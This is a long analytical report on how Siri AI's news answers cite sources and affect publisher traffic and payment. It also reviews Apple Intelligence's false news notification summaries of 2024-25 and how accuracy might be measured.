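Suppose Siri AI writes, "The Mill Street bridge is closed until March, and buses will use Ferry Road." It links to the Gazette, which reports only the closure, and to the bus company's site, which gives only the detour. Liu and colleagues count such a sentence as supported because the two pages together cover all of it. They give both links credit toward precision so that a system doesn't lose points for combining sources. If one linked page supported the whole sentence, another that supported only half of it would get no credit.

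If the link to the bus company were removed, coverage would be 0 of 1 under Liu and colleagues' method, which scores whole sentences. Splitting the sentence into two claims would give 1 of 2. Both methods are reasonable, but they produce different percentages for the same answer, so readers comparing coverage figures from two studies need to know what each study counted.

The hardest sentences to check are those that draw a conclusion from two pages. Suppose the Gazette reports that the bridge is closed until March, and a football club's site announces that its new stadium across the river will open in February. Siri AI writes, "The closure will delay the stadium's opening," and links to both. Neither page mentions a delay, and the club may have arranged another route for its fans. Under the "according to" test the sentence has no support, so coverage is 0 of 1 and precision is 0 of 2. But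 a hurried user who opens the links will find both the closure and the February opening date, and may well decide that the pages support the sentence.

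## Whether readers open source links, and what publishers can measure

A user who opens the Gazette's article on the Mill Street bridge can check whether it gives March. The Gazette also gets a visit, which it can use to show an advertisement or sell a subscription. If the user accepts the answer without opening the link, the date goes unchecked and the Gazette gets no visit, even if the link is perfect.

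No published study appears to have measured how often people open the links in Siri AI's answers. Most of the evidence concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above many of its search results, and people seldom open the links in those summaries.

### Clicks from Google's AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI summary (18% did), then looked at what each person had done after searching.

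| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is approximate. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so it missed clicks on later links, which readers had to expand the list to see. It also credited the summary with any click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which raises the figure. And Google may have shown something different in March from what Pew saw in April. Still, Pew is unlikely to have missed a large number of clicks.

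The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google doesn't show summaries at random. It produced one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone who asks a simple question may need only a date or a name. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Pew's data and found that the gap remained after controlling for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. For a plain keyword search, the odds of clicking a result were roughly half as high when there was a summary. The paper makes no causal claim, since people who see summaries may differ in ways the data doesn't record.

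An experiment can deal with that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space, and very few people noticed the change.

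When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. No outside link was clicked in 72% of searches with the summary visible and 54% with it hidden. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved much the same, as expected if the summary caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper puts the loss of clicks at 39.8%.

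In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, it comes to about three clicks per hundred summaries. That is more than Pew found, but readers still left the great majority of source links unopened.

Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which is probably the closest thing in the study to Siri AI. This group clicked 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google. The true gap may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. But many people in this group dropped out or got around the extension, so the comparison is only suggestive.

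Little of this evidence concerns news. Only 5% of the AI summaries in Pew's data linked to a news site, and Google restricts its summaries for breaking news.

### Evidence from news readers

People looking for news may click more. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post, now one of Apple's partner publishers, ran in October and November 2024. The experiment included 37,561 readers who used the Post's site search. Some saw ordinary results, and others saw the same kind of results with an AI answer citing up to five Post articles above them.

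In the group with AI answers, readers went straight to a cited article after about 14% of searches. Some reached the article through the ordinary results below the answer, so they clicked the citation itself after fewer than 14% of searches. The 14% figure is still far above Pew's 1%, probably in large part because these readers had already chosen to visit a newspaper's site and every link led to another page on it.

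Even there, readers opened 18% fewer articles per search, but they searched 29% more often, so each reader opened slightly more articles overall. That helps the Post because every search on its site leads to Post articles. But when someone asks Siri AI a follow-up question, the next answer may cite a different publisher. Lee and colleagues make the same point about services such as Google's AI Overviews.

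Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of survey respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source. The figure was 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never get news from chatbots. Only 9% of respondents in those markets get news that way. Among these users, 42% say they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

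The 42% figure and Pew's 1% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of page visits. Someone who opens a source in one conversation out of four might well call that "often". One of the survey's researchers also acknowledges in Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. Browsing records are better evidence of how many links people open.

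In the survey, wanting more detail was the most common reason for clicking in every group, but chatbot users cited it less often (51%) than people coming from search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users were more likely to click to verify the news or learn about its source, so at least some people use source links for checking.

Siri AI's click rate is probably closer to that of Google's summaries than to that of the Post's search. Many people ask Siri something because they want a quick answer, sometimes while driving, and early testers found its sources in a separate panel. Chapekis and colleagues note that Google may also hide sources on a phone until the user taps "Show more". This estimate of the click rate is a guess based on Siri AI's design, and a test could prove it wrong.

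### What publishers can see

The Gazette can't tell from its own records how often Siri AI uses its bridge article. Its server log shows when Applebot fetched the page, but Apple keeps copies, so one fetch could lead to a thousand answers or none.

The Gazette's analytics software records a visit from an answer only if the user opens the link, so it has no record of answers that nobody clicks on. It can identify Siri AI as the origin only if the link passes on a referrer, which is data showing where the visitor came from. Without a referrer, the visit may look as if the user had typed the Gazette's address.

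Apple could fill this gap with a report for publishers. Search Engine Journal found that, as of June 2026, Apple had not described any reports on how often Siri's answers include or cite a site, and had not explained whether visits would carry a referrer. Google provides some of this data. By August 31, its Search Console, a free tool for website owners, gave all sites a report on how often their links appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal.

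Apple does not seem to have announced a similar report since June. It may give partner publishers figures privately, since paying by use requires counting uses. PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026) suggested that such payments could show publishers how often an AI service relies on their work. That wouldn't help newspapers without an agreement, possibly including The Boston Globe, whose homepage came up in Scire's test.

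### The reported payment terms

Apple has published no financial terms. Everything known about them comes from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources.

The Wall Street Journal's August 12 report gave the first detailed account of the talks about multiyear agreements. In *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, Mendes quotes the terms. Apple had proposed "a variable compensation plan", under which it would pay publishers when it used their content, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget". Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI* contrasts the variable plan with the agreements of large AI companies such as OpenAI, which have typically offered publishers a guaranteed fee for broad access.

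The final agreements still base payment on use, according to The Information, citing two people familiar with them. It also reports that the payments come from a pool of money Apple has set aside.

The size of the pool is less certain. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) collects the published figures. Macworld, citing The Information, described a fixed pool of $100 million. India Today, crediting the Journal, gave "at least" $100 million, which may only restate "nine-figure". It is also unclear whether the sum covers a year or the whole contract. India Today added that publishers can leave if the agreement doesn't pay off, and can refuse to let Apple train models on their stories and still appear in answers. Thesis9 could not confirm any of these terms.

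### Used, cited and clicked

An article could count as "used" when Siri AI draws on it, when Siri AI cites it, or when a reader opens the link. These counts can differ, because Siri AI can draw on an article without citing it, and cite an article that nobody opens. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Apple divides $100,000 among three publishers in proportion to one of these counts.

| Publisher | Answers using it | Answers citing it | Clicks | Paid by use | Paid by citation | Paid by click |
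|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 600,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| The Gazette | 300,000 | 200,000 | 4,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Magazine | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The agency supplies basic facts for many answers, but Siri AI often links to another site's copy of its story, and a user who already has the fact has little reason to click. The magazine publishes long features that people want to read in full. If Apple pays by use instead of by click, the agency earns three times as much and the magazine earns a quarter as much.

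The reports suggest that Apple would pay publishers by use, but it would still have to define "use". If the model receives ten passages and cites three, Apple could count all ten or just the three. It is hard to tell whether an uncited passage influenced the answer, so "used" may in practice mean either "retrieved" or "cited". In the answer Scire got about the weekend's news, the top three stories had no links. A partner publisher behind one of those stories would be paid only if Apple counted retrieved passages.

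A fixed pool also makes each publisher's income depend on the others:

Payment = pool × the publisher's uses ÷ all partners' uses

In the example, each use is worth 10 cents. If Siri AI becomes twice as popular and the pool stays the same, each use is worth 5 cents. If Apple signs a fourth publisher and Siri AI uses that publisher's work 250,000 times, the agency's payment falls from $60,000 to $48,000, even though Siri AI uses the agency's work as often as before. Apple has promised to add more publishers, so its current partners have reason to care whether the pool will grow.

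A fixed payment pool has one advantage for partner publishers. Apple pays the same total however often it uses their articles, so it saves nothing by using websites it doesn't pay. If Apple paid 10 cents per use with no fixed total, it would save money each time it avoided a partner's article.

### Payment by use or a fixed fee

The argument for payment by use is that a publisher earns more when its reporting answers more questions, and Apple doesn't have to pay for an archive nobody asks about. It could also suit a small newspaper that couldn't negotiate a large guaranteed fee. If the Gazette is the only paper covering Mill Street, Siri AI needs it for every question about the bridge. But there may be few such questions, and Thesis9 notes that a usage pool could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles.

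The argument for a fixed fee is that the Gazette has to pay its reporters before it knows what people will ask Siri AI. It might spend four months investigating the company that repaired the bridge and publish a story that matters a great deal to the city but prompts only a few hundred questions. A guaranteed fee would help pay for that work, while payment by use would bring in almost nothing.

Payment by use could also reward copying. If Siri AI still selects the newest of several duplicate stories, another partner could rewrite the Gazette's story an hour later and collect the payment. A fixed fee gives publishers less reason to do this.

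Fixed fees also have problems. Agarwal and Sen, writing about Google, argue that small publishers, unlike large ones, lack the bargaining power to negotiate licensing agreements, and that publishers could become financially dependent on the company that pays them. They also doubt that any payment fully replaces visits, which help a publisher win subscribers and learn what its readers want. Visits also bring in advertising money. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found display advertising on well over half of the pages that Google's summaries cited.

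Paying publishers by use is probably fairer in principle than paying them a fixed fee, provided that they can check the count. Apple chooses the sources, designs the links and keeps the records of both. A fixed fee doesn't depend on those records, but a publisher paid by use has to trust Apple's figures unless its contract lets it audit them. Nobody outside the agreements knows whether Apple's contracts allow this.

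## The errors in Apple Intelligence's news summaries

People who don't open the links have only the answer's wording to rely on. Before Siri AI existed, Apple Intelligence summarized news alerts on iPhones, and in late 2024 and early 2025 some of its summaries were false even though the original alerts were accurate. According to one false summary, a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple turned the feature off for news apps in January 2025 and restored it later that year with a warning.

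These notification summaries are a separate feature from Siri AI, so their errors can't establish how accurate Siri AI is. But in both features, Apple gives a language model text that journalists wrote and shows users the model's version.

### How a notification summary works

An alert from a news app is usually a headline on the phone's lock screen. If the app sends several, the phone can stack them. From iOS 18.1, released in autumn 2024, Apple Intelligence on recent iPhones could replace the stack with one short summary.

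Suppose the Gazette sends three alerts in a morning, about the Mill Street bridge, a teachers' strike and a warehouse fire. Apple's software gives all three to a language model, which writes a few words on each: "Mill Street bridge closed; teachers begin strike; fire at warehouse." The user sees this line with the Gazette's name and icon, in place of the paper's own headlines.

The model apparently gets only the alerts, without the articles behind them. It shortens headlines that editors have already cut to the minimum, and it can't check the article for the meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

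The model that writes the summaries is probably also small. Apple's on-device model has about three billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). The models on Apple's servers are larger. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood that the on-device model produced the summaries. That would make sense for privacy, since the feature also summarizes personal messages. But small models generally misread difficult sentences more often than large ones.

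Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* explains that users can tap a summary to see the full text of the alerts. But in 2024 they had little reason to do so. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that the only sign of AI was a small icon, an arrow with two lines of text. Anyone who didn't recognise the icon would naturally have taken the summary for the publisher's own words.

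### Four false headlines

The best-known errors all date from a period of about six weeks.

| Date | App | What the publisher had reported | Apple's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2024 | The New York Times | The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| Week of December 9, 2024 | BBC News | Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had an "angry outburst outside court" | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" |
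| January 3, 2025 | BBC News | The darts player Luke Littler won his World Championship semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| January 3, 2025 | BBC Sport | A story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian tennis player | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

The evidence for the three BBC cases is strong. The BBC was both the injured party and the main source, but it published screenshots of the summaries. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows the false line about Mangione together with the accurate alert. Apple never denied the errors.

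The only evidence for the Netanyahu case is a screenshot that Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, posted on the social network Bluesky. The BBC could not verify it independently, and The New York Times declined to comment. The screenshot is probably genuine, since it shows the same kind of mistake in the same format and nobody seems to have disputed it.

A January 6 summary of a New York Times story about the fourth anniversary of the Capitol riot also appears to have been wrong. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* mentions errors in alerts from Sky News and The Washington Post, and Classic FM also names the Telegraph.

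None of this shows how often the summaries were wrong. The BBC found fault with four of the 11 news items in the four screenshots, or 36%. The true rate was surely much lower, because people share screenshots of mistakes and ignore the thousands of summaries that are fine. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but Apple did not disclose how many did.

The BBC couldn't calculate an error rate either. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone received a different combination of alerts. The BBC depended on readers to notice something odd and take a screenshot so that it could see what Apple had put under its name.

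### How accurate alerts became false

Researchers sort summary errors by which part of a statement is wrong. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes one such scheme, FRANK, by Pagnoni and colleagues. FRANK's categories include entity errors (the wrong person or thing), predicate errors (the wrong action) and circumstance errors (a wrong detail such as the time or place).

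"Netanyahu arrested" is a predicate error. A court had ordered an arrest, and the summary reported that the arrest had happened. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" and "Netanyahu arrested" share most of their letters, but only the first matches what happened. Kryscinski and colleagues, whom the 2026 paper also discusses, argued that counting shared words is a poor test of a summary because a summary can closely resemble a text and still contradict it. Apple couldn't have caught this error just by checking that the summary's words came from the alert.

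The Mangione summary is also a predicate error, but it is harder to explain. The BBC's alert began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to mention his fight against extradition. The model reduced the alert from 19 words to four. In headline shorthand, "CEO shooting suspect" means a man suspected of shooting a chief executive. The model may have treated the shooting as the day's news and dropped the chief executive, which left Mangione as the only person who could have been shot. That is a guess, but it would explain why the summary said he had shot himself. A person reading the whole alert would understand that he was alive.

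The darts summary wrongly reported Littler's semi-final win on Thursday night as a championship win. The summary with the error about Nadal correctly stated that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the final, so someone with both BBC apps could have read on the same day that Littler was champion and that he had yet to play for the title. Apple has not described any step in which its software compares summaries from different apps.

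Littler won the final a few hours later that evening, so the false summary became true. It still misrepresented the BBC's alert, which had reported only the semi-final.

The Nadal summary is an entity error. The model kept Reis da Silva's Brazilian nationality but replaced his name with that of Nadal, who is Spanish. It may have merged two alerts, if the phone had also received one about Nadal. Or it may have supplied the name from its training text, which would have contained far more about Nadal than about Reis da Silva. To find out which happened, Apple would need the complete stack of alerts from one of the affected phones. Summarising each alert separately would prevent merging, but it wouldn't stop a model from inserting a famous name learned in training.

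### Complaints and Apple's replies

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, within days of the feature's launch in the UK, and asked it to fix the problem. The BBC argued that audiences had to be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

The following Wednesday, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press freedom group, called on Apple to remove the feature. In a statement carried by KEYT, Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology desk, called AI systems "probability machines" and added that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". TechSpot reports that RSF wanted AI systems kept off the market for summarizing news.

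Berthier's comparison to dice is a slightly misleading explanation of the error. A language model does usually pick its next token partly by chance, but Apple could make it always choose the likeliest one. If the model had misread the headline about Mangione, it might then have produced the same false summary every time. Berthier's stronger objection was that attributing automatically generated false information to a news outlet damages the outlet's credibility. The BBC had checked its story and reported it correctly, but a reader could still have blamed it for the mistake.

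Apple first replied on January 6, 2025, three days after the errors about Littler and Nadal. It said Apple Intelligence was in beta and the summaries were optional, and encouraged users to report any that were "unexpected". It also promised that an update "in the coming weeks" would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text.

Phone owners could choose whether to use the summaries, but Apple's reply did not offer the BBC a choice. Berthier objected that the promised label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to work out whether the information was true. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, called the product "clearly not ready". The National Union of Journalists (NUJ), which represents journalists in Britain and Ireland, demanded that Apple remove it. The union's general secretary, Laura Davison, asked for "action that goes beyond an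 update" in Prolific North's *NUJ backs BBC over Apple Intelligence ‘fake news’ summaries*.

The critics were right about the label. A reader who saw it would have been less likely to blame the BBC for an error, but it can't show which of three items is false. Apple said it offered the summaries so that people could "scan for key details", but someone who has to open every alert to check the summary might as well have read the alerts. The time saved may justify an occasional mistake in summarizing a busy group chat, but a false report that someone has shot himself is much more serious.

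Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reports that on January 16, Apple sent developers a test version of its next update that switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple described the summaries as "temporarily unavailable" and promised to bring them back once it had improved them. The change reached everyone else with iOS 18.3, so most users could still receive news summaries until then.

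Apple kept the feature for other kinds of apps but made the summaries easier to recognise. According to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*, Apple put them in italics, labelled the feature as a beta, warned that summaries might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

The BBC and the NUJ welcomed the pause. Séamus Dooley, the NUJ's assistant general secretary, called in InPublishing for "increased scrutiny" of any new version. RSF demanded that Apple keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Neither a language model nor a newspaper can meet that standard, but a newspaper can correct its own headline, whereas the BBC had to persuade Apple to act.

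In December, Willison had argued that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Apple could hardly arrange that review, because each phone generates its own summaries from a different set of alerts. It could, however, let publishers send a very short headline with each alert and display those headlines one after another. Summaries would be less flexible, but an editor would have approved every word.

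### The return in iOS 26 and the position in iOS 27

Apple restored news summaries on July 22, 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. iphonewalle's *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), which reproduces a MacRumors report, reports that Apple said it had improved the summaries and addressed problems that could cause confusion over headlines. Apple released them to the public that autumn in the final version of iOS 26.

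This time Apple asked users before summarizing their notifications. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes the technology site Ars Technica on the new setup screen, where people could choose summaries separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who chose news saw a warning in red, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The news summaries appeared in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence had written them, and 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows that they looked different from summaries for other apps.

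The warning is unusually frank, since it describes exactly what went wrong in the summary about Netanyahu's arrest warrant. But Apple shows it when someone turns the feature on, and that person may then read summaries for months. The italics and the note are probably more useful because they appear every time.

It is much less clear whether the summaries became more accurate. Apple does not seem to have published error rates from before or after the pause. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* expressed scepticism when the summaries returned, but it had only early examples from a test version. There has been no other scandal on the scale of January 2025, perhaps because Apple improved the model, or perhaps because fewer people turned the summaries on or readers who saw Apple's label stopped blaming publishers.

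The only systematic test came from AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes how Apple's on-device model summarised ambiguous texts, such as those in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions matched a stereotype. The Decoder reports that a Google model with a third as many parameters invented one in only 6% of the same situations, so a small model doesn't have to guess as often as Apple's did.

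AppleInsider points out that AI Forensics deliberately made its texts ambiguous and ran them through developer tools. These figures are therefore not an error rate for news alerts. Most headlines are clearer than the test texts, but they also leave out words, and the test showed that a year after the suspension Apple's model still sometimes filled a gap with something the text didn't contain.

iOS 27 still has notification summaries. Apple's guide explains that the phone can condense "long or stacked notifications" and that users choose which apps to include. The guide doesn't exclude news apps, so they are presumably still eligible. It doesn't mention the red warning either, but a guide need not describe every screen, and Apple may well have kept it. The model behind the summaries may be new, because Apple planned to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. If so, AI Forensics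 tested a version that iOS 27 no longer uses.

### How a Siri AI answer differs

Siri AI writes a news answer only when someone asks for one, and it can use much more text than a stack of alerts contains. The figures for Siri AI in the table come from the system prompt a user extracted in June, so Apple may have changed them since.

| | Notification summary | Siri AI news answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | An alert from an app | A user's question |
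| Model works from | The alerts, often one headline each | Passages from web pages, ten by default |
| Length | A few words per story | Roughly 75 to 190 words, plus optional detail |
| Appears to come from | The publisher | Siri |
| User can check it by | Tapping to see the alerts | Opening a linked page |

This design should make an error like "Netanyahu arrested" less likely. If someone asks Siri AI about Netanyahu and the court, the search will probably return passages from several articles, most of which mention a warrant more than once. The answer is also long enough to include "issued a warrant for his arrest". A full report on Littler's semi-final would almost certainly mention that the final was still to come. Siri AI can also use the larger models on Apple's servers, which should interpret a phrase like "CEO shooting suspect" more accurately.

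A question also helps the model identify what the user wants to know, such as the result of the final when the user asks "Has Littler won the title?" But a question can also contain a false assumption. If someone asks "How did Littler win the title?" on the afternoon before the final, the search may return reports of the semi-final, and the model could describe that match as if it had decided the championship.

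Siri AI loses much of its advantage when the question is broad. In Scire's test, the answer about Boston linked only to homepages. If the model worked from those pages, it had to compress the headlines of several unrelated stories into one answer, which is very close to what the notification model did. "What's in the news?" is also one of the most natural questions to ask an assistant, especially out loud, when people want a short reply.

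Siri AI can also mix up stories in ways that a notification summary could not. The notification model worked on alerts from one app at a time, while a search can return passages from ten sites. If one article is about a little-known tennis player and another quotes a famous one on the same subject, Siri AI could attribute the news to the famous player, as the notification model did with Nadal, and link to both articles. A user who opened only the second link would find the famous name on the page and might not check the first.

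Siri AI's answers are better for publishers than notification summaries in one respect. A summary replaced the BBC's own words inside what looked like a BBC alert, whereas a Siri AI answer comes from Siri, so users are more likely to blame Apple for an error. This protects the BBC less if the answer begins "According to the BBC" or has a BBC link beside a false sentence, because both attribute the claim to the BBC more explicitly than an icon does.

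Apple Intelligence's news summaries were easier to check than Siri AI's answers. A user could tap a summary once to see all the text the model had condensed, then compare the two in seconds. Users can't do this with Siri AI's links, because they can't be sure the linked page shows the text the model used.

Publishers still have difficulty finding errors because Siri AI writes each answer for one person. The BBC would again depend on users sending screenshots. Users may send fewer this time, because people who ask Siri AI a question often don't know the answer and may not notice an error. The false alert about Mangione appeared unprompted on the phones of people who already knew the story.

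Nobody has published a test of how faithfully Siri AI reports news articles, so how much its design helps is still a guess. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other assistants that search the web. The BBC and The Washington Post, whose alerts Apple Intelligence garbled, are now partner publishers. Their agreements may well give Siri AI more of their reporting, but they can't stop a model from misstating an accurate source. In December 2024, the model had an accurate BBC headline about Mangione and still got the story wrong. The Wall Street Journal recalled that year's false headlines when it reported on Apple's talks with publishers in August 2026, and TechRepublic described them as "a source-quality concern", though the sources were accurate.

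## What Apple's promise of "accurate, up-to-date" answers says

In its November 30 press release, Apple wrote that the publisher agreements expand Siri AI's ability to provide "accurate, up-to-date information" from the web and help it deliver responses that are "even more timely and accurate". The first claim describes something Siri AI can do, so a wrong answer doesn't disprove it.

The second claim, "even more accurate," presumably means more accurate than Siri AI was before the agreements. A comparison should be easier to test, but Apple published no error rate from before or after the agreements and didn't describe any test. The claim would be true whether the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 39% or from 4% to 1%.

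Apple's description of Siri AI's web answers as "accurate" also seems to be new. In June, Apple promised "up-to-date answers on virtually any topic" and claimed accuracy only for dictation. On its product page, Apple likewise promises "detailed, up-to-date insights" from Siri AI and "improved accuracy" for dictation. Dictation is much easier to score because a tester can compare the words on the screen with the words spoken, while scoring a news answer requires first deciding what to compare it with.

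Apple promised only that the agreements would help Siri AI give accurate, up-to-date answers, but some coverage overstated this. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will answer news queries after Apple strikes deal* (2026), Apple made the agreements "to make sure that Siri AI provides accurate, up to date news".

In August, MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026) pointed out that the false notification summaries had embarrassed Apple and given it an incentive to get news right. That incentive makes Apple's claim more believable, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

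Apple has published related figures before. heise online's *Tim Cook* reports that in 2024 Apple tested its models with prompts designed to provoke harmful content or false information, and that its server models gave unwanted responses to 6.6% of them. This figure doesn't measure errors on ordinary questions or news, but it does show that Apple is willing to publish a percentage when the result is favorable. When The Washington Post asked chief executive Tim Cook that year whether Apple's AI would avoid hallucinations, meaning statements the model makes up, he answered, "Honestly, I would say it's not quite 100 percent."

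### The beta label and Apple's warnings

Apple was less confident further down its November announcement, where it described Siri AI under "Availability" as "currently available in beta". A beta is a version people can use while the company is still finding and fixing faults.

Users also see the beta label. The instructions for turning on Siri in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* include a button marked "Try Siri AI (Beta)" and another for going back to the old version, "Siri Classic". The instructions don't mention that answers may be wrong.

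PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026) notes that the original Siri also had a "beta" label when it came out in 2011, and that Apple dropped the label two years later. PhoneArena thought its return would give Apple "a graceful out" if the new assistant hallucinated. That is a little unfair, since a company that expects faults ought to warn people about them. But "beta" covers everything from a software crash to a false death toll, so it does little to help users decide which answers to check.

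Apple does describe particular faults when it has identified them. PhoneArena's *Apple reveals Siri AI known issues and workarounds* lists several from the eighth test version of iOS 27. In one, when a user selected a few photos from a search and told Siri to send them, Siri might send every photo from the search. Engineers can reproduce and fix a fault like that, but a misreported news story may come from one combination of question and search results and never happen again in the same form.

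The clearest warning to users was a line advising them to verify important details, which Lara saw under every answer in the June beta. If Apple kept that line, every "accurate, up-to-date" answer on a screen comes with advice to check it, but someone listening in a car may not hear it.

Apple's legal terms go further. The usage terms for Apple Intelligence, which cover Siri AI by name, deal with matters such as daily limits and age restrictions. They do not mention accuracy, but they add to the software licence that each user accepts for their device. Apple's *visionOS Software License Agreement* for the previous generation of Vision Pro software disclaims any guarantee by Apple or its content providers of the "accuracy, completeness, reliability, or timeliness" of data that Apple's software displays. The same clause adds, "You should evaluate the outputs generated by artificial intelligence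 for accuracy".

That licence predates Siri AI, but Apple probably uses much the same language for iOS 27. If so, the contract does not guarantee the timeliness or accuracy that Apple promises in its press release. Such disclaimers are common and are not evidence that the answers are bad, but a user who relied on a wrong answer would have trouble treating the press release as a guarantee.

Under the licence, Apple also takes no responsibility for checking the accuracy of other companies' material and provides links to other websites "solely as a convenience to you". A source link in a Siri AI answer would therefore not mean that Apple had checked the linked article.

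Apple is much blunter in its *Support Assistant Terms of Use*, which cover a separate AI tool for customer support. There it warns that the models may generate "incorrect, misleading, incomplete" outputs. It also tells people not to rely on the tool "as your only source of information", which would be good advice for news questions too.

### Four parts of accuracy

Apple has not defined "accurate", and for a news answer the word can mean several things. An answer is true if it matches what happened. It is faithful if it matches its source, even if the source is wrong. It is current if it reflects the latest information available when the user asks. An answer can be all three and still mislead by leaving out context.

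Suppose a train derails outside the city at 7:30 a.m. At 9 a.m., police announce 12 deaths. At 1 p.m. they lower the figure to nine, because two hospitals had counted the same three victims, and add that six passengers are missing. At 6 p.m. they raise it to 11, after rescuers find two bodies in the wreckage. The other four missing passengers had walked home. Investigators later establish that all 11 victims died within minutes of the crash.

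The Gazette updates its article after each announcement. Its 1 p.m. version opens with "Nine people died" and mentions the missing passengers a few paragraphs down. At 2 p.m., a user asks Siri AI how many people died. The table shows scores for five answers Siri AI might give, each with a link to the Gazette.

| Answer at 2 p.m. | True | Faithful | Current | Enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
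| "Twelve people died." (from the 9 a.m. version) | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Nine people died." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Eleven people died." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Police have confirmed nine deaths." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Police have confirmed nine deaths, and six passengers are missing." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer "Twelve people died" is faithful to the article but out of date, because Apple's software gave the model the morning version. The same answer would have been current at 10 a.m., so a tester has to record when they asked the question.

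The answer "Nine people died" is up to date but inaccurate, because at 2 p.m. two of the victims were still in the wreckage and nobody had counted them. It would be harsh to call this Siri AI's mistake, since the true number wasn't available yet, but the user still gets a false number.

The answer "Eleven people died" is true only by luck. The model may have used the number of ambulances as the number of deaths. A tester who checked the answers that evening against the latest police figure would mark "eleven" correct and "nine" wrong, although "nine" better reflected what was known at the time.

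Adding "police have confirmed" makes the answer with nine deaths true, since police had confirmed nine, but many readers would still take that number as close to final. The last answer is the best of the five because it tells readers that six passengers were missing, so they would expect the number to rise.

Timeliness and accuracy can also conflict, because first reports of a disaster are often mistaken. At 9:05 a.m., an assistant that receives news within seconds would wrongly answer "twelve", while a slower one might find no figure and say so. Apple therefore can't assume that making answers "more timely" will also make them more accurate. It could reduce the conflict by having Siri AI give the source and time of a disputed or changing figure. For example, "At 9 a.m., police reported 12 deaths" would remain true even if the count later changed.

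A tester would need a copy of the page as the model received it to check whether an answer is faithful to its source, and a record of what publishers had reported by the time of the question to check whether the answer is up to date. The truth may take days to come out, and two careful testers could disagree about how much context an answer needs.

### Tests of the beta, June to August

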